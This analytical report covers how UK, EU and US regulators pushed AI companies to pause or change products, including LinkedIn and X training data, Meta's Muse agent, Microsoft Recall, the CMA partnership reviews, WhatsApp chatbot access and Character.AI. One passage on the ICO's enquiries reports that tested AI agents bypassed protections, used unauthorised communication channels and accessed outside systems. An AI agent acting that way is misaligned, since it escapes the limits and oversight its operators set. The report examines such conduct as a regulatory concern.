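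The email of 18 June cannot by itself explain a halt that came 94 days later. Press exposure looks like the trigger, since the news story appeared two days before the halt. But publicity alone doesn't explain where LinkedIn stopped. The story concerned members around the world, and BBC News' *LinkedIn suspends AI training using UK user data* reported that the policy still applied outside the UK, the EU, the EEA and Switzerland, which were exempt. If embarrassment had been enough, LinkedIn would have had as much reason to stop in the United States, where 404 Media is based. Most likely, the story alerted the ICO or gave it a reason to press harder, and LinkedIn gave in where a regulator had a relevant law to enforce.

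The suspension lasted 368 days. On 23 September 2025, the ICO announced in an update to *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024) that LinkedIn would resume training in the coming weeks. LinkedIn had improved the information it gave users, made it simpler to opt out and allowed more time to do so. Meta had made nearly the same changes in the UK in a quarter of the time, under the same regulator and law.

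LinkedIn's own timetable may account for much of the difference. In March 2025 it told the DPC that it planned to train its own generative AI models on EU and EEA members' data from early November. The UK resumption, announced in late September, came only weeks before that date. LinkedIn seems to have prepared the UK and EU training together. If so, the UK pause could have lasted a year without the ICO holding LinkedIn back. The length of a pause is therefore a poor measure of how hard a regulator pushed, because a company that does not urgently need the data can let the pause continue.

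In the EU, LinkedIn substantially modified its plan to train AI on members' data, but it did not stop any training at the DPC's request. It had already kept EU members' data out of the training that 404 Media uncovered, and there is no public evidence that a regulator had asked it to. The DPC spent several months reviewing the new plan, and the training went ahead in November 2025, as LinkedIn had proposed. According to the DPC (2025), LinkedIn agreed to use fewer kinds of personal data from a shorter period, improved the measures that kept under-18s' data out, and added filters for sensitive material on certain pages and groups, including content related to trade unions.

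Narrowing the training data arguably helps members more than improving the opt-out form, since it protects people who never read the notice. The DPC obtained this restriction without a halt, probably because LinkedIn approached it eight months before the planned start of training. Meta had allowed about three months in 2024, and its plan met serious resistance less than two weeks before the start date. With so little time left, the DPC could hardly have negotiated changes unless Meta first agreed to wait.

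The DPC again asked for a report, this time within five months of the start of training. It said it had "not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's use of the data, but saw no need to intervene further for the time being.

### X and the AI agents of 2026

By late 2026 the companies had a new source of training data. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user, may read the user's email and direct messages to do its work. Those messages also contain information about the people who wrote them, who haven't consented and probably don't know the agent exists.

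X, which had already clashed with the DPC over its chatbot Grok, offered such an agent, called Grok Bot. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (17 November 2026), citing a Politico report, said that X had trained AI models on information about third parties that Grok Bot had gathered. The DPC considered this a serious concern and asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had. The headline of Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* was stronger, saying that X "may not" use third parties' data for now. The EconoTimes account gives no indication of a binding order, so the case counts as informal pressure.

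In 2024, X refused the DPC's requests over Grok and gave way only after the DPC went to court, but in 2026, by the published account, it stopped when asked. The earlier court action is an obvious reason for the change, because it had shown X that the DPC was willing to go beyond requests. The DPC's *Data Protection Commission Announces commencement of inquiry into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2025) also gave X a second reason to avoid provoking the regulator, as it announced a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok.

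This is what the enforcement pyramid predicts, although one company's change of behaviour cannot prove the theory. The data at issue also differed. The 2024 dispute concerned the public posts of X's European users, a much more established source of data than the private information that a new agent happened to collect. X may have given up the private information more easily because it was worth less.

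On 4 December 2026 the DPC (2026) announced that several technology companies had planned to train models on data from private messages, obtained through AI agents or similar tools, but had committed not to. It did not name the companies or say how many there were. X may be one of them, but the description does not fit it well, because the DPC referred to plans and X had reportedly already used such data.

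These commitments look more durable than Meta's or LinkedIn's pauses. When Meta stopped in 2024, the DPC had concerns but had not declared the plan unlawful, so Meta was free to return with a better version. This time the DPC stated that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR". The usual remedy of a clearer notice and an easier form would not help much either, because a company can offer these to its own users but has no comparable way to reach everyone who has ever sent those users a message.

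The DPC was less absolute about health data and other data that the GDPR specially protects. It told the companies not to train on such data unless they fully complied with the law. Several companies had promised not to use it, and talks were continuing. Because the companies are anonymous, outsiders cannot check whether they keep their promises. The DPC said it would work to ensure that they did and take further action where necessary.

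Press coverage is a less convincing explanation here than in LinkedIn's case. The reports about X appeared in mid-November, while the DPC described several weeks of contact with a number of companies, most of which had received no publicity over these plans. The DPC's firm view of the law is a more convincing reason for their retreat, particularly for companies that had not yet started and had little to lose by dropping the idea.

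### Data the companies had already used

Halting training prevents further use of the data but does not remove anything from a model already trained on it. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information warned users in June 2024 that training on personal data "cannot simply be reversed". Open Rights Group (2024) made the same point in its complaint to the ICO, adding that Meta had said it could not honour the right to be forgotten once personal data had gone into its AI systems.

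Meta's pause avoided this problem because it came 12 days before the planned start, so there was nothing to delete under the new plan. However, the Hamburg regulator noted that Meta also trained on data from outside providers and might already have used it, and the pause did not cover that data. The problem returned when training resumed. Meta had promised to leave anyone who objected before training began out of that round and all later ones. It made no equivalent promise to people who objected afterwards, and Open Rights Group criticised it for not saying whether they could have their data removed from a finished model.

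It is uncertain whether LinkedIn had used UK data. The ICO wrote that LinkedIn had "suspended" training on it, which implies that the training had begun. But The Record reported that the ICO had stopped the feature before it reached UK users. If the ICO's wording is accurate, some members' posts may have remained in LinkedIn's models throughout the year-long suspension. The ICO did not mention deletion when LinkedIn stopped training or when it resumed.

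Deletion mattered most in X's case because, by Politico's account, X had already trained on the third parties' information. EconoTimes reported a suspension but no deletion, and the DPC's statement of 4 December concerned only future training. After the 2024 court action, by contrast, X deleted data it had collected for training Grok, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is the only deletion on public record among the training-data disputes described here, and the DPC had to go to court before it happened.

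## UK supervision that changed AI products without stopping them

A regulator can also get a company to change an AI product without stopping its sale or delaying its launch. The company hands over documents, answers questions and agrees to some changes, and the regulator then follows up. The ICO has supervised large AI developers this way since 2025, and in 2026 several UK regulators did the same with Muse, an AI agent made by Meta.

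### The ICO's foundation model programme

In January 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) began consulting on how data protection law applied to generative AI, and it received more than 200 responses. That December Almond (2024), the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, reported a "serious lack of transparency", especially about training data, in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people how you're using their information*.

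The following year, the ICO set up a programme to supervise foundation model developers. It chose 11 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and xAI. According to Stan, its criteria were the risk that a company would break the rules, its share of the UK market and its use of higher-risk training data. A small developer with few UK users would probably escape attention.

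*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO expects these developers to identify a legal ground for training on personal data, tell people about it meaningfully, let them exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce the risk. Much of the evidence for this is in internal documents, such as the data protection impact assessment, which the ICO also requested from LinkedIn, and the legitimate interests assessment, in which a company justifies relying on legitimate interests instead of consent.

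The ICO paused its work with xAI after opening a formal investigation into Grok, which left ten companies in the talks. xAI's case reminded those ten that the talks could lead to a formal investigation. The ICO said it would keep working with developers that engaged constructively, but would intervene where companies exposed people to avoidable harm.

### Changes made and changes promised

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that the ten companies had made, or committed to make, changes to how they handled personal data. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives one example of each:

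- Anthropic had updated its privacy policy for non-users, meaning people whose data it may hold although they have never used its products. The policy now explains the different purposes for which Anthropic uses personal data as it develops a model.
- Apple said it would update its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment. It would add details about why it processes training data, its safety measures and the filters it uses to exclude some material.

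Press accounts treat the other eight companies as a group. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), for example, lists clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards, but does not match them to companies. The coverage does not establish how many of the ten companies had changed anything by October. None of it mentions a developer that stopped a training run, withdrew a model or gave up a source of data. It also does not mention any request to stop, so the ten companies cannot be counted as having refused one.

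Anthropic and Apple both changed what they tell people or the regulator about their training, but not necessarily the training itself. Better explanations still have some value, particularly for non-users, who cannot object to a use of their data that they have never heard of. The ICO may not be solely responsible for these changes, because the EU's AI Act also gave the companies a reason to explain their training. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

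The ICO acknowledges that current training practices "present technical challenges" for complying with UK data protection law. In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, Heaton (2026) mentions the unsolved problem of how to remove a person's details from a model that has already learned from them. Poireault adds that outsiders can sometimes extract a model's training data, which may include passwords.

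Another problem is data that the law specially protects, such as information about health or religion, which a company may use only under certain conditions. Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that none of these conditions fits model development neatly, yet a developer that collects data broadly will probably collect some of this data too. As a partial solution, the EDPB has proposed in draft guidelines to sometimes tolerate incidental collection if the company did not intend it, could not easily have predicted it and took steps to stop the data from spreading. The company's use of the data would also have to resemble a search engine's.

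The ICO obtained better documents and safeguards, and raised the legal difficulties with the government. A stricter regulator might have asked developers to stop training until they had solved these problems. One practical reason the ICO did not was that a developer would probably have refused to stop training a major model, given the cost. Another was that ministers had asked it in January 2026 for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", building on its earlier commitments to support economic growth (ICO, 2026). A regulator with that task is likely to prefer changing a product to stopping it.

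### Questions about AI agents

The ICO also announced on 8 October that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. It asked about recent tests and uses of AI agents. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and accessed outside systems, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

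DIGIT reports no request to stop the tests or withdraw an agent. On the same day, the ICO invited developers, users of agents and other experts to submit evidence by 20 November. The ICO plans to use the responses in new guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Meta launched Muse in the UK four days after that deadline, so the regulators had to negotiate over the product before the ICO had written its detailed guidance.

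### The launch of Muse

Muse is a personal AI agent that can send emails, book travel, chase refunds and make purchases through apps the user connects to it. It launched in the United States in September 2026. By 9 November it had more than 11 million users in the US and Canada and was due in the UK within weeks, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026).

UK regulators had already begun to coordinate. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the ICO, the CMA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services. On 30 October its members published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applied to personal agents. On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers, setting out what they expected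 of firms launching these products (DRCF, 2026).

Some firms had contacted the regulators early, but "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", according to the letter, as quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026). The passage names no company. Meta was an obvious candidate because its launch was only eight days away. It had told the CMA of its plans several weeks before the launch, but it might have been slower to approach another regulator.

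The regulators' complaint to ministers points to a weakness in this kind of supervision. UK law does not generally require a company to clear a new AI product with the ICO or the CMA before launch, so the regulators can negotiate changes in advance only if the company comes forward or they hear of the plan some other way. The complaint also raised the pressure on reluctant firms, because ministers can propose a law that makes early contact compulsory.

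Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November. The same day, the CMA (2026) said that Meta had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers, after several weeks of talks. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) notes that the CMA did not specify which clauses had changed. Its headline overstates the CMA's role, since the CMA described talks and did not claim to have imposed anything. The CMA was still in discussions with Meta and would review how Muse worked in practice. With the other regulators, it also set up an online form for people to describe their experience of AI agents.

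In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the ICO said it had made Meta's legal responsibilities clear before the launch. Users and the wider public had to be able to understand and control how Muse used their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme so that the ICO could examine the technology, user experience and feedback as the product developed.

The FCA told technology firms in general to assess whether their agents gave financial advice, promoted financial products or provided payment services. A firm that did any of this could not avoid financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider, according to The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026).

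Meta had already left some financial features out of the UK version of Muse. At launch, the US version could read bank statements and look up balances, investments and mortgage details to give personalised guidance, but the UK version could not. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* that Meta would connect Muse to UK banking services only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needed.

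Withholding a feature in one country is strictly a halt, even though the rest of Muse went ahead. But licensing law probably explains this halt better than persuasion does. A company generally needs the FCA's permission before it connects to customers' bank accounts or gives regulated financial advice, whereas data protection law has no similar requirement for most products. The clearest restriction on Muse therefore came in the one area where Meta might have needed permission to launch.

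### Microsoft Recall and the question of credit

In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), the ICO said that its engagement had changed products and services at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and that an estimated 18 million people in the UK would benefit. That figure is an estimate of everyone in the UK who uses AI, not of how many people the changes affected. The ICO did not say which Microsoft product it meant. The best-known candidate is Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft delayed in 2024.

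Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for a new line of computers due on sale on 18 June. Recall would save an image of the user's screen every few seconds and use AI to let the user search the images for almost anything they had seen. Microsoft said the images would stay on the computer. Within days the ICO announced that it was asking Microsoft about the safeguards, but it did not publicly ask the company to delay the feature.

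Security researcher Kevin Beaumont then examined an early version of Recall and found that it stored the text from the screen images in a database that malicious software could easily read. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a free tool that extracted the contents. On 7 June Microsoft announced that it would turn Recall off by default, encrypt the database and make users confirm their identity before searching it. Six days later Microsoft removed Recall from the June launch. It released a test version in November and began the general release in April 2025, about ten months late.

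The researchers' findings explain the delay much better than pressure from the ICO does, although the sequence of events doesn't rule out the ICO as the cause. Encryption and identity checks directly addressed the flaws the researchers had found. Microsoft also delayed Recall worldwide, whereas LinkedIn kept using members' data in countries outside the regulators' reach when the ICO intervened. And Microsoft was under pressure over security in the United States, where its president testified to Congress about earlier failures on the day it postponed Recall.

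The ICO may still have influenced the details. Leaving Recall off by default dealt with a privacy concern as well as a security one, and Microsoft knew the regulator would examine whatever it released. But the enquiries alone would probably not have delayed the product for ten months. The researchers had public proof that the feature was unsafe, which the ICO did not have when it first wrote to Microsoft.

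### Whether a changed product is the better result

One argument for seeking changes instead of a halt is that halts often lead to similar changes. When Meta and LinkedIn resumed training in the UK, they had improved their notices and made it easier to object. The ten developers agreed to similar changes without stopping. If a pause achieves only a clearer notice and a better objection form, a regulator might as well ask for those at the start and spare the company the delay. Modification also lets people keep using a product they find helpful.

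However, pausing a product gives a company more reason to finish changes quickly than promising improvements while the product stays on sale, because the company cannot resume until it has satisfied the regulator or decided to defy it.

The main objection is that outsiders cannot easily check whether companies keep their promises. This is truer of some changes than of others.

| Change | What outsiders can check |
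|---|---|
| Anthropic's updated privacy policy | The wording, but not whether practice matches it |
| Apple's promised update to its legitimate interests assessment | Little, unless Apple publishes the assessment |
| Meta's fairer terms for Muse | The final terms, but not what the CMA changed |
| Muse without UK banking features | Whether the features are missing |
| Meta's reports to the ICO on Muse | Nothing, unless Meta or the ICO publishes them |
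| Microsoft's encryption of Recall | Whether it works, through independent testing |

Halts can be as hard to verify as modifications. Anyone can see that a company has withdrawn an app, but only LinkedIn and perhaps the ICO could know whether LinkedIn had stopped training on UK members' data. The difficulty depends more on whether the activity is internal to the company than on whether the regulator asked for a halt or a modification.

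The voluntary reporting scheme is the weakest of these arrangements for the public. OpenAI agreed to one on 2 December 2026, when its Dots assistants reached more UK users, and the ICO announced it in almost the same words it used for Muse. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* notes that neither announcement gives a start date, a reporting schedule or a list of what would count as a problem. The ICO has also reportedly refused to release its correspondence with Meta about Muse.

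If the ICO doubts a voluntary report, it can, unlike the public, put the same questions in an information notice, which the company must answer truthfully. It could also ask for signed assurances like those it already accepts in place of some investigations, and publish them. Users and researchers could then compare the product with definite commitments, which would be little burden to a company that meant to keep them.

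Modification works best when the fault is in a notice, a contract term or a setting, because the company can correct these without giving up the product. It works less well when the problem is personal data already inside a model. Timing is also a problem with agents, because the ICO will learn most about Muse by watching people use it. By then many of them may depend on it, and withdrawing a feature will cost Meta far more than leaving it out at launch would have.

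## Competition inquiries into AI partnerships and market access

The CMA's talks with Meta over Muse concerned consumer law. Since late 2023, competition authorities in the UK, the EU and the US have also examined who controls the leading AI developers and whether large platforms shut out rival chatbots.

### What competition law can reach

Merger control applies when one company gains control over another. UK law recognises three levels of control, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains in *Open and shut*. The lowest is material influence over a company's policy, the next is the ability to determine that policy (de facto control), and the highest is full legal control. Moving from one level to the next can also count as a merger. The CMA can intervene only if the target has a large enough UK turnover or the two companies together supply at least a quarter of some product or service in the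 UK.

Competition law also forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. A company can do this by tying, which means making customers take a second product along with the one they want, or by refusing rivals access to a platform they need. In addition, the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the biggest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms.

None of these rules depends on whether an AI system is dangerous. A safe assistant on a dominant platform may harm competition much more than a dangerous model from a small developer. The usual remedies put more AI on the market, because they open platforms and loosen exclusive contracts. The main exception is tying, which an authority can remedy by making the company unbundle the second product. In July 2025 Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, began investigating Meta for building its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. An order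 to separate them would remove an AI feature from an app that people already use.

### The CMA's partnership reviews

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and four days later OpenAI announced his return, with Microsoft's support. The CMA opened a review on 8 December to find out whether Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it.

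After 453 days, the CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, and that the CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership. It added that this was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns. The CMA could not act on Microsoft's existing influence because Microsoft had gained it in 2019 and the time limit had passed. The CMA had chosen not to investigate at the time, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK.

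Nearly all of this work took place before the formal stage. The CMA launched the merger inquiry on 4 March 2025, the day before its decision, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). By then it had been sending the companies compulsory information notices for more than a year, and their answers had changed its view of the partnership. OpenAI at first said that Microsoft had no material influence over it. Microsoft later acknowledged that it had this influence, and OpenAI then gave examples of how Microsoft used its position.

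The review had no visible effect on what OpenAI released. For instance, OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in December 2024, a year after the review began.

In March 2024, Microsoft recruited the core team of Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, and obtained access to its intellectual property. The CMA's review first considered whether hiring a company's staff could be a merger. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* treats a development team as the core of any business that builds AI models, so acquiring one may count as a merger even without other assets. The CMA found that the deal was a merger but cleared it. Inflection was not a strong competitor to other consumer chatbots, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA clears Microsoft and Inflection AI transaction*.

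The CMA did not decide whether Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic gave it material influence over the company, because Anthropic's UK turnover was too low and the companies' combined share of supply was too small, according to a CMA statement quoted in the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. In November 2024, the CMA ended its review of Google's partnership with Anthropic after deciding that Google had not acquired material influence.

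| Partnership | CMA's question | From call for comments to decision | Result | Known changes during the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Had Microsoft gained control? | 453 days | No merger | Microsoft gave up its board observer seat and loosened its exclusive supply of computing power |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Was hiring the team a merger, and did it harm competition? | 133 days | Merger cleared | None public |
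| Amazon and Anthropic | Was the investment a merger, and did it harm competition? | 156 days | Thresholds not met | None public |
| Google and Anthropic | Was the partnership a merger, and did it harm competition? | 112 days | No merger | None public |

TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics attributed the OpenAI decision partly to government pressure on regulators to promote growth. The CMA's published reasoning supports its conclusion with examples of OpenAI finding investors and business partners independently. However, the CMA removed much of the evidence from the published decision for commercial confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check how close the case was.

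### Microsoft's observer seat

In December 2023, the month the CMA's review began, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's parent non-profit. It gave up the right in July 2024.

Scrutiny plausibly contributed to Microsoft's decision to give up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. Microsoft's role in OpenAI's governance was one of three possible sources of control that the CMA examined. On 8 July Microsoft sent the CMA a submission arguing that OpenAI was independent, and it gave up the seat the same month. The CMA later cited the loss of the seat as a sign that Microsoft's influence had limits, which helped Microsoft's case.

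But the CMA did not publicly ask Microsoft to leave, and it has not claimed credit. Microsoft said it no longer needed the seat because OpenAI's new board had made good progress, and the board had gained several independent members by then. Even if scrutiny was the real reason, the CMA may not deserve all the credit. RTÉ's *UK probes Amazon partnership with AI firm Anthropic* reports that US and EU regulators had been examining similar partnerships.

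Microsoft also gave up little by surrendering the seat. It kept its investment, its licence to OpenAI's technology and its regular contact with OpenAI's managers. Scrutiny produced at most a change in governance and did not stop or alter any AI system.

The change in computing supply mattered more to the result. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier, but in January 2025 it announced that OpenAI could get new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft did not take up a right of first refusal. The CMA gave particular weight to this change and closed the case six weeks later. Its decision links the change to OpenAI's demand for computing power, which is enough to explain it without regulatory pressure. The new terms also allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a joint venture that planned an initial investment of $100 billion in AI infrastructure. If the CMA's review did contribute to the new terms,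 it helped OpenAI train larger models sooner.

### The FTC's partnership study

In January 2024 the FTC sent compulsory orders under section 6(b) to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It sought information on the terms of the companies' AI partnerships, the reasoning behind them and their likely effects on competition. The market study was separate from the FTC's consumer protection inquiries into chatbots.

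A year later, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it costly for developers to change cloud provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that rivals lacked. The report did not require the companies to change anything, and the study did not lead directly to an enforcement case.

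Since the FTC asked only for information, the study is no test of whether the companies would have stopped anything on request.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Authorities went much further when Meta shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants had reached users through the interface that businesses use to send WhatsApp messages. In October 2025 Meta announced new terms that banned general-purpose AI assistants from this interface. The ban would apply from 15 January 2026 to assistants already using it, and would leave Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp.

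The AGCM acted first. In December 2025, before the ban took effect, it ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy while it investigated. The European Commission had opened its own investigation that month, initially leaving Italy to the AGCM.

On 9 February 2026 the European Commission sent Meta its preliminary objections and warned that it intended to impose interim measures (*Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion*, 2026). On 4 March Meta let rival assistants back in, but for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, considered the fee too high for rivals to sustain (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026).

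The Commission repeated its threat on 15 April and extended the case to Italy, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. In May, Meta also offered rivals a free month, as Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports.

On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before October. By then rivals outside Italy had faced the ban or the fee for 145 days. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can impose daily penalties on top of a fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

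Meta changed its policy twice in response to the threat of an order, but neither change gave rivals what they had before. A company that expects to lose may offer just enough to weaken the case for an order. The Commission could reject these offers because it had the power to impose a binding order instead. The order against Meta was only its second interim order under the EU competition rules in force since 2004, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

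Meta called the order "regulatory overreach", as quoted by Chan (2026) in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. It appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it on the case. An appeal does not automatically suspend such an order, but a court can. In 2001, a court suspended an earlier interim order against the data company IMS Health, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*.

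The Commission published its full decision on 20 October 2026. It rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The main investigation and the appeal remain.

These orders stopped a contract policy and kept AI products available. It was Meta that had cut chatbots off from their users.

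### Apple's withheld features

On 21 June 2024, a week after Meta paused its AI training in Europe, Apple announced that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a new set of AI features, from EU users that year. It blamed uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act (DMA). No regulator had publicly asked for the delay, which Apple chose in response to the law. The features reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025.

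Two years later Apple again delayed a product in the EU, this time Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, notes that this delay had no timeline. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple said that EU regulators had rejected all its proposals over several months. It argued that the Commission's reading of the DMA would give any rival assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections.

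The Commission replied that the decision was Apple's alone, because nothing in the DMA prevents a company from launching new products in the EU. Chan (2026) reports in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* that the Commission's spokesman said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. Apple described the same 18 months as a gradual rollout of its own solution.

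The two accounts can be reconciled, because the DMA does not forbid Siri AI but attaches a condition that Apple says it cannot meet safely. Apple still planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on Mac computers and its Vision headsets, whose operating systems the Commission has not brought under the DMA. This suggests that the law affected Apple's choice, but it does not show whether Apple was more worried about users' privacy or about helping its competitors.

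Neither delay counts as a halt obtained by informal pressure. No known request preceded the 2024 delay. In 2026 the Commission was in close contact with Apple, but it wanted Siri AI to launch with equal access for rivals, and it refused Apple an exemption rather than asking it to stop.

No competition authority is publicly known to have halted an AI deployment by informal means. No company is publicly known to have refused a request to halt one either, because the authorities were asking for information, fairer terms or access for rivals. Counting these inquiries as failed attempts to stop deployments would therefore make informal pressure look weaker than it is. The inquiries provide more evidence of what competition authorities want from AI companies than of what those companies would give up if asked.

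## US consumer protection letters, information orders and subpoenas

US consumer protection authorities have also mostly asked AI companies for information, in their case about harm to users. They tend to step in later than European data protection regulators. The United States has only narrow federal privacy laws, on subjects such as children's data, so the FTC usually has no rule like those in the GDPR to cite against a model still being planned.

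The FTC has to show that a practice is unfair or deceptive. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC can act on likely harm, but evidence is much easier to find once people are using a product.

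State attorneys general add to the pressure because there are many of them and each can sue. If 44 of them sign a letter and each has an independent 5% chance of suing, the chance that at least one sues is about 90%. The real chance is probably lower, because attorneys general often investigate together and wait for one another.

### Letters and orders about companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Concern about these products grew after October 2024. That month, according to Futurism, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after a sexual and romantic relationship with one of its chatbots. Several states then began investigating the company, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

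On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about children's safety. Eleven days earlier, Reuters had revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The attorneys general warned the companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children, but did not ask any company to withdraw a product.

On 11 September the FTC sent compulsory orders under section 6(b) to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The FTC asked how the companies tested their chatbots' safety as companions, limited their use by children and told parents about the risks. The inquiry was a mild threat by the standards of the enforcement pyramid, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it would consider children's safety while keeping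 the United States in the lead in "this new and exciting industry".

The orders should not have surprised the industry either. According to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), FTC Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a market study of companion chatbots and children's mental health.

In December, 42 attorneys general sent a more specific letter to chatbot developers, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They were worried about chatbots that flattered users or reinforced their delusions. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safeguards such as independent audits, safety tests before release and procedures for recalling a harmful model. A recall procedure would make a later halt easier, but the attorneys general did not ask for a halt.

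### Why Character.AI shut out minors

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reports that the company would first limit minors' time with chatbots, then cut them off by 25 November. Adults kept the full service. This is best counted as a halt for one age group, because minors lost the product's main function.

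The announcement came 48 days after the FTC's orders, but the company was under pressure from several directions.

| Date | Event | Source of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Lawsuit |
| December 2024 | More families sue, and the Texas attorney general opens an investigation | Lawsuits, state inquiry |
| 14 August 2025 | Reuters reports on Meta's chatbot rules | Press |
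| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies | State letter |
| 11 September 2025 | FTC sends orders to seven companies | Federal inquiry |
| Mid-September 2025 | More families sue, and bereaved parents testify in the Senate | Lawsuits, Congress |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots but vetoes a stricter one | Legislation |
| 28 October 2025 | Senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors | Legislation |
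| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces the restriction | |
| 25 November 2025 | Deadline for the restriction | |

The December letter came too late to influence the decision. The Senate bill probably did too, since a company is unlikely to have planned a change of this size overnight, although it may have known that the bill was coming. No law required the step. California's governor signed a law that called for safeguards, such as reminding minors that they were talking to a machine, but vetoed a bill that would have barred many companion chatbots from serving minors.

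In its announcement, Character.AI cited recent news reports and questions from regulators. It did not name the regulators, and the states had been investigating it for longer than the FTC had. It also had a reason to mention regulators and not the lawsuits, because the families' lawyers could have used any link between the restriction and their claims. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company describing its measures as "extraordinary steps" that it believed were right.

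Outside accounts give more weight to the lawsuits. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) also mentions regulatory pressure, and Bloomberg Government names lawmakers and "a raft of lawsuits". Character.AI settled several of the lawsuits in January 2026, about ten weeks after announcing the restriction in October, so it may already have been considering a settlement then.

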